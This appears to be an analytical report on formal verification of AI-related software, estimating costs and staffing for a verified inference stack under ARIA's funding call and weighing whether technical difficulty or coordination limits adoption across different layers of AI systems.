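In its cybersecurity call, ARIA planned to fund three to six teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team at £2–3 million to attack what they build. Each team must deliver production-ready software, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear account of what the proofs assume. Suggested targets include the AI inference stack, servers for the internet protocols SSH and TLS, and proof checkers.

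The work runs in eight-week cycles from September 2026 to November 2027. A team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The red team can watch the whole process, so it can look for weak specifications before its attack week.

A six-week build period is short for this kind of work. The xv6 proof took 102 days, or about two and a half build periods, so a team verifying something as large as a small kernel has to spread the work over several cycles. ARIA allows this and encourages applicants to choose targets whose early stages are useful on their own.

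Teams must publish their specifications and proofs but keep ownership of their software. If they have taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may require them to make the code open source or reassign the commercial rights itself.

Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argues for trying this now. In one example, the organization that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to port zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Ammann also warns that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard. ARIA's budget has no separate line for that work.

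The call also helps estimate costs. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, or up to £1.4 million over about seven cycles, which is around half of a grant. If the smallest grants go to teams of two and the largest to teams of four, the rest is £420,000 to £440,000 per person-year. Some of that will pay for overheads and equipment, but it is about four times the $135,000 used earlier, which now looks too low for staff of this kind.

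ARIA has since funded eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The projects have had time for only one full cycle, so it is too early to judge the call by its results.

### Other funders

DARPA's current programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), funds tools that would let ordinary developers produce proofs and keep them current as part of their normal work, whereas ARIA funds small teams that already include experts. PROVERS follows HACMS, in which specialists did most of the verification. If PROVERS succeeds, it will help most with maintenance, since a company can bring in outside experts for a first proof but needs its own staff to update the software every week.

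Private money has gone mainly into automated mathematics. In late 2025, Axiom and Harmonic, two start-ups whose systems write Lean proofs, raised $64 million and $120 million respectively. Each raised more than ARIA's whole programme has for cybersecurity. The philanthropic AI for Math Fund awarded $18 million to 29 projects that year. This private funding strengthens the case for ARIA's decision to leave proof-writing ability to others, but it does little to pay for models of GPUs or specifications of servers, which have few other uses.

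### The supply of specialists

There is no reliable count of the people who can do this work. Lean's mathematics library and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs each have at least several hundred contributors, but many of them formalize mathematics and have never verified a system. The teams behind finished systems are small. The original seL4 paper has 13 authors, and two people directed the xv6 proof.

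ARIA's call gives some indication of the demand for staff and the supply. Eight projects with two to four people each would employ 16 to 32 people, not all of them proof specialists. ARIA originally planned for at most six building teams, so it evidently had enough good applicants at that scale. But it asks for expertise in security, systems engineering, formal methods and AI-assisted work, and it set up a matching service for applicants with only some of these. It also normally requires most of the work to be done in Britain, which limits the pool further.

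Far fewer people know the more exotic methods. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood her series of articles on it. A planner who chooses a theory like that has to train almost everyone, including the reviewers.

Training times are equally uncertain. The traditional route is a doctorate, which takes three to six years, longer than most of the programmes described here. Agents have removed much of the need to write proofs by hand, so a good systems engineer might now learn to direct the agents in six to twelve months. That range is a guess, and nobody has yet shown that engineers with so little training can recognize a bad specification.

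### A plan for a verified inference stack

Suppose a company wants a verified inference stack of 100,000 lines for one family of models on one type of GPU. About 60,000 lines receive requests, schedule them and manage the cache, 25,000 run on the GPU, and 15,000 control access and network traffic. The team writes new code designed to be verified instead of verifying an existing server.

The theorem should establish that every answer matches the output of a short reference program that adds numbers in a fixed order. It should also establish that one customer's private data never affects another customer's answers, and that every accepted request receives an answer or an error message by a deadline, provided the hardware works. The theorem does not cover leaks through response times, and it assumes that the GPU's compiler, driver, firmware and circuits work correctly.

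#### Staff

The low case describes an expert team working on a system that is easy to divide into parts. In the high case, the team is less experienced and the parts are harder to separate.

| Role | Main work | Low (person-years) | High (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification authors | State the properties and the behaviour of each part | 4 | 12 |
| Proof architects | Choose abstractions and interfaces; direct the agents | 8 | 40 |
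| Reviewers | Read the definitions; look for bad programs that satisfy them | 2 | 8 |
| Domain experts | Supply knowledge of GPUs, inference and security; test the GPU model | 4 | 12 |
| Other engineers | Build, test and deploy | 12 | 104 |
| Total | | 30 | 176 |

The proof architects' 8 person-years come from the xv6 rate. The 40 person-years come from the earlier estimate of 13, which assumed ten parts and quadratic growth, multiplied by three to allow for a team less expert than xv6's.

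Suppose two reviewers each read 10,000 lines of definitions four times, as the project changes, and a 20,000-line GPU model once. At 50 lines an hour, they need 2,400 hours in total, or one and a half person-years. In the low case, this leaves half a person-year for trying to defeat the specification.

The last row is the largest and depends on the AWS record, where compilation and testing took twice as much effort as specification, proof and implementation together. The high case keeps that ratio, while the low case halves it on the assumption that agents also speed up ordinary engineering. Halving the ratio in the high case too would reduce its total by 52 person-years, which is more than the whole budget for proof architects.

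#### Money

Staff cost $250,000 per person-year in the low case and $500,000 in the high case, which is close to the figure implied by ARIA's grants. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the budget is:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $7.5 million | $88 million |
| Agents and computing | $3 million | $34 million |
| Red team | $1 million | $12 million |
| Total | $11.5 million | $134 million |

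The low case for computing starts from the $104,000 that the xv6 agents would have cost at the token prices assumed earlier. Scaling that to 100,000 lines gives about $1.6 million, which the budget roughly doubles to cover failed attempts and GPU rental. The high case assumes five teams that each spend ARIA's maximum of £200,000 every eight weeks for four years. The red team's fees are based on ARIA's prices. Five projects share the cost in the low case, while one project pays for a whole team in the high case.

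These totals end at the first release. Keeping four people to maintain the proofs would add $1–2 million a year, plus the agents' repairs.

One of ARIA's teams, with two to four people working for 15 months, provides 2.5 to 5 person-years. At the estimate's low-case rate for all staff, that is enough for about 8,000 to 17,000 lines, which could be a valuable part of an inference stack but not a full production server.

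#### Schedule

| Phase | Low (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit, train and settle the scope | 3 | 9 |
| Verify a pilot | 3 | 6 |
| Write the specifications and interfaces; test the GPU model | 4 | 9 |
| Prove the parts and combine them | 8 | 12 |
| Run beside the existing server, under attack by the red team | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 48 |

The last phase follows the example of AWS, which ran its new engine alongside the old one for a year. A company that skipped this phase would save six to twelve months but lose its best chance of finding a specification that is wrong in practice.

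On average the project employs 15 people in the low case, including 6 specification authors or proof architects, and 44 in the high case, including 13. One company could probably hire that many. Ammann, however, hopes for a worldwide effort like the one to prepare computers for the year 2000, which involved thousands of teams. A thousand projects of this size would need 6,000 to 13,000 such specialists, far more than any available evidence suggests exist. An effort on that scale would therefore need reusable specifications or much better tools for non-specialists.

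#### An early test that could stop the project

The pilot should cover the part of this stack most likely to make the plan fail. That part is a cache with shared prefixes, a scheduler that batches requests, and one GPU program that reads the cache, perhaps 5,000 lines altogether. Request parsing would be easier to verify but would reveal little about the rest.

The most useful thing to measure is how effort grows with the size of the code. The team verifies 2,500 lines, then adds the other 2,500 and verifies the whole, recording the hours people spend on each half. The second half will take about as long as the first if effort is proportional to size, but three times as long if effort grows with the square of size, because the whole then takes four times as much effort as the first half alone. The team should record time spent on general tools separately, because including it would inflate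 the hours for the first half and hide the growth.

I would stop or redesign the project if the pilot produced any of these results:

- The second half takes more than twice as much human effort as the first. The stack is then probably not dividing into parts, and the earlier estimate for an undivided server was 126 person-years even at the xv6 team's productivity.
- Proof architects spend more than 2 person-years on the 5,000 lines, which is the high case's rate.
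- Tests on the real GPU keep contradicting the model, and the manufacturer will not explain why.
- The verified code needs more than one and a half times as many GPUs as the existing server to handle the same traffic.

The thresholds are judgements, and a company with spare GPUs might accept slower code. But it should set its thresholds before the pilot starts, when nobody has results to defend. By the end of the pilot, the project would have employed five people for six months in the low case or ten people for fifteen months in the high case. Their salaries would come to about $0.6 million or $6.3 million, around 5% of the total budget in each case.

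If the pilot fails, the company could still verify something smaller. One of ARIA's example targets is an output path that forces every answer, tool call or command from a model through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are adequate. This is a much weaker guarantee than proving an inference server correct, but the proof doesn't require a model of GPU arithmetic.

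The xv6 rate, the AWS ratio and ARIA's prices come from records or published budgets. The size of the stack, the salaries, the threefold difference in productivity, the reading speed and the length of each phase are assumptions. The pilot can replace the productivity assumption with a measurement within six to fifteen months. The amount of testing and deployment work, which accounts for almost 60% of the labour in the high case, will remain uncertain for longer.

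## Judging whether technology or coordination is the tighter limit

One way to judge whether technical difficulty or a lack of coordination limits formal verification more is to imagine removing each in turn. If every AI company and government agreed to run only formally verified systems, they would have to switch off the ones that current technology can't verify. If a free tool could specify and prove any property, firms that still ran unverified systems would be doing so because of incentives or a lack of coordination.

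Let b be a firm's own gain from verification, such as fewer breaches and new customers, and let B be the gain to everyone, including the firm. Let c be the cost of the specification and proof, and l the revenue the firm loses because its verified product is slower, later or less capable than its rivals'.

- If b > c + l, the firm verifies its product without any agreement.
- If b < c + l < B, verification is worthwhile for society but not for the firm. An agreement, a law or a subsidy could close the gap, so coordination is the limit.
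- If c + l > B, or nobody can produce the proof at any price, technology is the limit. An agreement would only force firms to withdraw the product.

For an inference server, l could easily exceed c. If a company spends $2 billion a year on inference hardware and the verified server needs 10% more hardware, the extra hardware costs $200 million a year. The high estimate for the whole verification project was $134 million. The size of this loss is hard to predict from past projects, since the AWS engine was about three times as fast as the one it replaced, while IronFleet's replication system had less than half its competitor's throughput.

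### The case for coordination

The argument has three premises. A verified system costs more or does less than an unverified one. A firm that accepts this disadvantage alone loses ground to its rivals. Firms will not tolerate that for long, so either they must all agree to accept the disadvantage or a government must impose it on all of them.

The clearest evidence for the first premise is in Kolly and Segerie's account of Dalrymple's plan. They expect that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulated world takes a lot of computing. The plan also needs AI close to human ability to write the world model, so the pause would come when laboratories would lose the most by stopping. Kolly and Segerie think the plan could fail quickly if some laboratories refused. One reader of a later version understood the plan to aim for about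 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, and doubted that firms would accept this without worldwide enforcement.

In the later review of the plan, Segerie judged international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected, but thought this was true of every other plan. Segerie's main concern was still the missing prototypes, so the review supports both sides.

ARIA's change of course is the other main evidence. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would assess the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped its demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. In May 2026, ARIA wrote that timely international consensus had become less likely and that it would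 instead work on making society more resilient.

ARIA does not explain this judgement, and in his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple mentioned only the speed of AI progress. ARIA adds on its programme page that this progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk AI openly. The reasons may be connected, because a gatekeeper rule is easier to agree on when a few companies hold the dangerous models than when anyone can download one. ARIA's statement is an informed funder's opinion about politics, and it does not show that the gatekeeper would have worked if governments had agreed.

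Supporters of this view can reply that an agreement would help create the missing technology, because a pause gives researchers time and a joint programme gives them money. Dalrymple also argued that a technical plan can make agreement easier. Companies and countries may be more willing to join a coalition if they can see how its members would share control of the result. Dalrymple acknowledged that this works only if decision-makers believe even the winner of an AI race faces a real risk of catastrophe.

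### The case for technical difficulty

The opposing argument is that an agreement can require only what someone can produce. Nobody can prove the properties people most want from advanced AI, or even specify many of them. A treaty that required such proofs today would in effect ban the systems it covered. Some people would welcome a ban, but it is a different policy and doesn't need formal verification.

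In a review under Kolly and Segerie's post, a sceptic who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person found it implausible that anyone could use it to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer considered such a factory close to the minimum for a useful system, and wanted to see prototypes early because they would probably fail. ARIA later invited proposals for small prototypes of the gatekeeper workflow in environments such as Atari games.

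The same reviewer doubted that companies would pay for verification even if everything worked, and another commenter found the technical problems daunting but thought governance was the key problem. Opinions under the post are therefore a poor guide to which limit is tighter. The lack of a working prototype is better evidence, and it points to technology, because a small prototype would not have required any agreement between laboratories.

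Even ordinary software is harder to verify when the hardware it runs on lacks a formal description. ARIA's cybersecurity call points out that processor designers usually specify their instruction sets only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities are discovered when two implementations behave differently. A proof about machine code cannot start until someone turns that prose into a formal model.

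However, results from autumn 2026 considerably weaken the argument that technology is the tighter limit for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test uses a short program to pass an input to the library, and Claude turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size. The total given in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) averages about 1.5 million lines per library.

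*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the theorems cover only inputs under 64 MB on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, but not that its answers are correct. Even so, they cover 123 existing libraries, far more than any team of people had verified.

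Google DeepMind's agents went further on a smaller target. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report a proof of the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The proof has more than three million lines of Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

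Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs have come to require less effort, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their conclusion matches what happened on xv6. It also means that AI systems remain technically difficult to verify, because the behaviour of networks and their effects on the world are the hardest things to specify and model.

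Those who consider technology the tighter limit can answer the coordination argument by saying that better tools make agreement unnecessary. If the tools reduce c and l far enough, b exceeds them and firms adopt proofs out of self-interest. Past cases of adoption are the best test of this claim.

### Adoption without a treaty

Browser makers adopted verified cryptography without any agreement to do so. Mozilla put verified code into Firefox in 2017, and Google's Chrome uses code from Fiat Cryptography, an MIT project that generates arithmetic routines together with their proofs. Mozilla did not have to wait for anyone else, because a browser with a verified routine can still communicate with any server that follows the same published standard. The verified code was also fast, so users did not have to accept slower performance.

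CompCert appealed to aviation engineers for speed as well as safety. Engineers who write flight-control software often turn off compiler optimizations because they have to show that the machine code matches the source, and optimized code is hard to trace. A proof that the compiler preserves the program's behaviour could let them turn optimizations back on. Airbus engineers evaluated CompCert on flight-control software for this reason. An evaluation is weaker evidence than routine use on airliners, and CompCert's best-documented certified use is in controllers for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

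AWS's decision was even simpler, because it owned both authorization engines and would have suffered from any mistake. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, who is now a vice-president at AWS. Since it employs him in that position, AWS presumably expects to use more proofs, though his appointment does not show how many of its services have them.

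In all three cases, the verified component did the same job as its predecessor through the same interface, and its speed was a reason to adopt it, or at least not an obstacle. A single organization could decide to adopt it. This supports the technology side's reply, but only for components like these. A gatekeeper that blocks most of an AI system's actions makes the product less useful, and a year's pause delays it. Cheaper proofs would reduce c in both cases but do little to reduce l.

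### Rules that reward proof

Aviation regulators have accepted proofs for more than a decade. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the main airborne software standard, DO-178C, lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if it justifies the method and its assumptions. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380. DO-333 does not require proofs, and some testing on the real hardware remains compulsory. It therefore increases b only for firms that would otherwise pay for expensive tests.

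Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, is a less encouraging example. The highest of its seven assurance levels requires a formal model of the security policy and a formally verified design, but not a proof about the code. A kernel with a proof like seL4's therefore gets little extra credit for the hardest part of the work, and its manufacturer still has to produce the rest of the paperwork.

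More than thirty countries accept each other's Common Criteria certificates, but since 2014 they have generally done so only up to the second assurance level or for products that meet a jointly agreed profile. Some European countries have recognized higher levels among themselves for certain products, such as smart cards. Governments have had a common scale for formal assurance since the 1990s, but they still do not generally accept each other's certificates at the highest levels, where proofs count. A manufacturer that earns the top level in one country therefore cannot expect full credit for it everywhere else.

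### Why proven techniques still spread slowly

Cost was long the main obstacle to formal verification. Most firms could not realistically afford a proof before 2026, so we can infer little about coordination from slow adoption up to then. The cost is now falling, but several other obstacles remain.

Software companies rarely pay for the damage their errors cause, because their licences usually exclude liability. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30–40% of it to attacks on code alone, without tricks such as phishing. It concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the public. ARIA extrapolated from older figures and assumed a defence far beyond anything that exists, but B is clearly much larger than any one supplier's b. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to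 products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and should narrow the gap between them for some kinds of harm. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Buyers could also create demand, but most cannot tell a strong proof from a weak one. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that outsiders used to trust claims about systems such as seL4 because of the researchers' reputations, extensive peer review and years of use by others. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than those checks can handle. A supplier that has proved functional correctness may then earn no more than one that has proved something trivial. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A procurement officer could apply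 this rule now by asking for the theorem, its assumptions and the version of the program it covers.

Open-source maintainers, by contrast, lack the time to deal with what others send them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. That backlog is Anthropic's own and doesn't include the reports that volunteers would still have to review. Proofs need less review than bug reports, but a maintainer who accepts one has to keep it valid as the code changes or let it lapse. A 1.5-million-line proof would therefore have little appeal to maintainers unless someone also pays for the agents that repair it.

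These are coordination problems in the broad sense, since each party waits for others to ask, pay or check, but none of them requires a treaty to solve. For example, one large cloud provider could solve much of the maintainers' problem for the libraries it depends on.

### What the proposals of late 2026 ask for

If governments and companies were close to requiring proofs, their recent proposals should show it. As reported, none of the main ones does.

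Signatories to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed it in November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

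Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

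Several of these proposals would allow for proofs. A regulator that approves releases could accept a theorem about a model's isolation as part of the evidence, and so could whoever judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act might do more than either, because it would raise b for every developer without specifying a method. But a company could satisfy the reported terms of all these proposals with tests, monitoring and human oversight alone.

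Both sides can cite this as support. Governments are not coordinating on proofs, and legislators would be unwise to demand guarantees about AI behaviour that nobody can provide. Technical difficulty is a weaker reason not to demand proofs about the software around the model. A law could reasonably give companies several years to put a kernel with a machine-checked isolation proof between their most capable models and the internet.

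Researchers have come closer to agreement than governments. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included scientists from Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University, has sections on specification and on verifying that a system works as specified. Agreeing that a problem deserves research is much easier than agreeing to wait until it is solved, so the agenda is weak evidence of whether their governments would accept a binding rule.

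### What makes a proof acceptable to someone else

An agreement based on proofs would also require each party to rely on others' proofs. ARIA argues that a proof's value is limited by how many parties are willing to act on it, and lists this as an open problem. A rival government would need a specification it accepts, evidence that the proof applies to the system in use, and a way to check both without access to trade secrets.

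A shared specification is partly a political document, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom, which a proof assistant cannot determine. Kolly and Segerie ask who would negotiate the requirements for a powerful system, and mention countries, religions, companies and future generations as possible parties. Narrow technical properties avoid most of these political questions. For example, American and Chinese engineers could probably agree on what it means for one program to be unable to read another's memory, and each side could then run its own checker on the same theorem.

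Linking the proof to the deployed system is mostly an engineering problem. If the theorem concerns a compiled program, anyone can compute that program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any byte changes. When the server starts, a security chip records the hash of the software the server loads and signs the record with a key from the manufacturer. A customer or inspector then compares the signed hash with that of the program in the theorem. This procedure, called remote attestation, requires trusting the chip's maker and assuming that the server's owner has not tampered with the chip. The second assumption is less safe when the owner is a government with its own laboratories.

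Current proofs often fail this test even without tampering. Anthropic's theorems concern RISC-V versions of the libraries, while most servers use Intel, AMD or Arm processors, and the Signal proof covers a test program that isn't used to send messages. When *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared, seL4 ran on seven kinds of processor, but the complete chain of proofs down to the machine code was current for only one. The other six ran the same kernel with much less evidence that it was correct.

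Weights are easiest to keep secret when the proof is about the inference server. That proof can hold for any weights, so the company need only publish a hash of them to show that it has not changed the model. A proof about what the network does depends on the weights. To keep them private, the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It could also let an inspector's program examine the weights inside a protected area of the processor that neither side can read. ARIA considers both approaches relevant but says they need further work at this scale.

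In the comments under the post, Kolly, writing as Gabin, thought that the formal world models probably should not be public, but conceded that secrecy would make it harder to coordinate internationally and involve many researchers. A country is unlikely to trust a guarantee that depends on a world model it cannot read.

A proof also provides no information about systems that its owner has not declared. A government could supply flawless proofs for ten data centres and run an unverified model in an eleventh. Any treaty would still need inspections, intelligence or a count of AI chips to detect this, and better provers would not make any of these methods easier.

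### A verdict for each layer

The tighter limit differs between the parts of an AI system, and so does the kind of coordination that might help.

For the software around the model, incentives are now a tighter limit than technology. Agents have verified a small kernel and proved narrow properties of many libraries, and AWS has shown that a verified component can replace an unverified one in a busy service. The field lacks someone with a reason to pay for integration and upkeep. Large buyers, liability rules and certification credit could provide that reason without an international agreement. This judgment would be wrong if a major buyer offered a good price for verified components and competent suppliers repeatedly failed to deliver them.

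For the inference server, technology is still the limit, though perhaps not for long. Nobody has produced a verified production server, and the GPU is the hardest part. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that a start-up called SF-Tensor is formalizing PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia's GPUs, in order to prove GPU programs correct. Nvidia's own software then translates PTX into machine instructions that Nvidia has not fully documented. Extending the proofs to those instructions, as the xv6 proof did for its processor, would probably require Nvidia's help, which is a coordination problem with a single company. If someone releases a verified server that needs less than about 10% more hardware and AI companies still don't adopt it, incentives will have become the limit here too.

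Technology is by far the tighter limit on verifying the behaviour of trained networks. The networks that current tools can verify are thousands of times smaller than large language models, and most of the properties people care about have no specification. Agreement among all the major laboratories would not change either fact within a year or two, although a long pause would give researchers more time to work on both problems. A proof of one clearly useful property for a frontier model, over a realistic range of prompts, would be enough reason to reconsider this judgement.

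For guarantees about effects on the world, the tighter limit depends on how broad the guarantee is. Coordination is the limit for a narrow guarantee, such as that a DNA synthesizer will refuse listed sequences. A customer who wants a forbidden sequence can go to a supplier without the check, so the guarantee is worth little until nearly all suppliers adopt it. Technology is the tighter limit for a broad guarantee that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, because nobody has an adequate world model or specification to agree on. If that problem were solved, coordination would probably become the limit soon afterwards, given what the gatekeeper would cost the companies that use it.

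| Layer | Tighter limit in late 2026 | Observation that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Incentives: liability, procurement, upkeep | Well-funded suppliers fail to deliver proofs that buyers want |
| Inference server | Technology, mainly models of GPUs | Companies ignore a verified server that runs almost as fast |
| Trained network | Technology | A useful property proved for a frontier model, which companies then decline to use |
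| Narrow effects on the world | Coordination among suppliers | Suppliers agree to install the check, but nobody can prove that it works on their machines |
| Broad effects on the world | Technology first, then coordination | A gatekeeper works in a realistic setting and companies refuse to adopt it |

The last of these observations is the most informative and could take fairly few resources to obtain. A gatekeeper that safely controlled a simulated electricity grid, while allowing most of the actions a good human operator would take, would show how much usefulness is lost. If the loss were small, firms might adopt gatekeepers for their own reasons. If it were large, governments would at least know what they were asking companies to give up.
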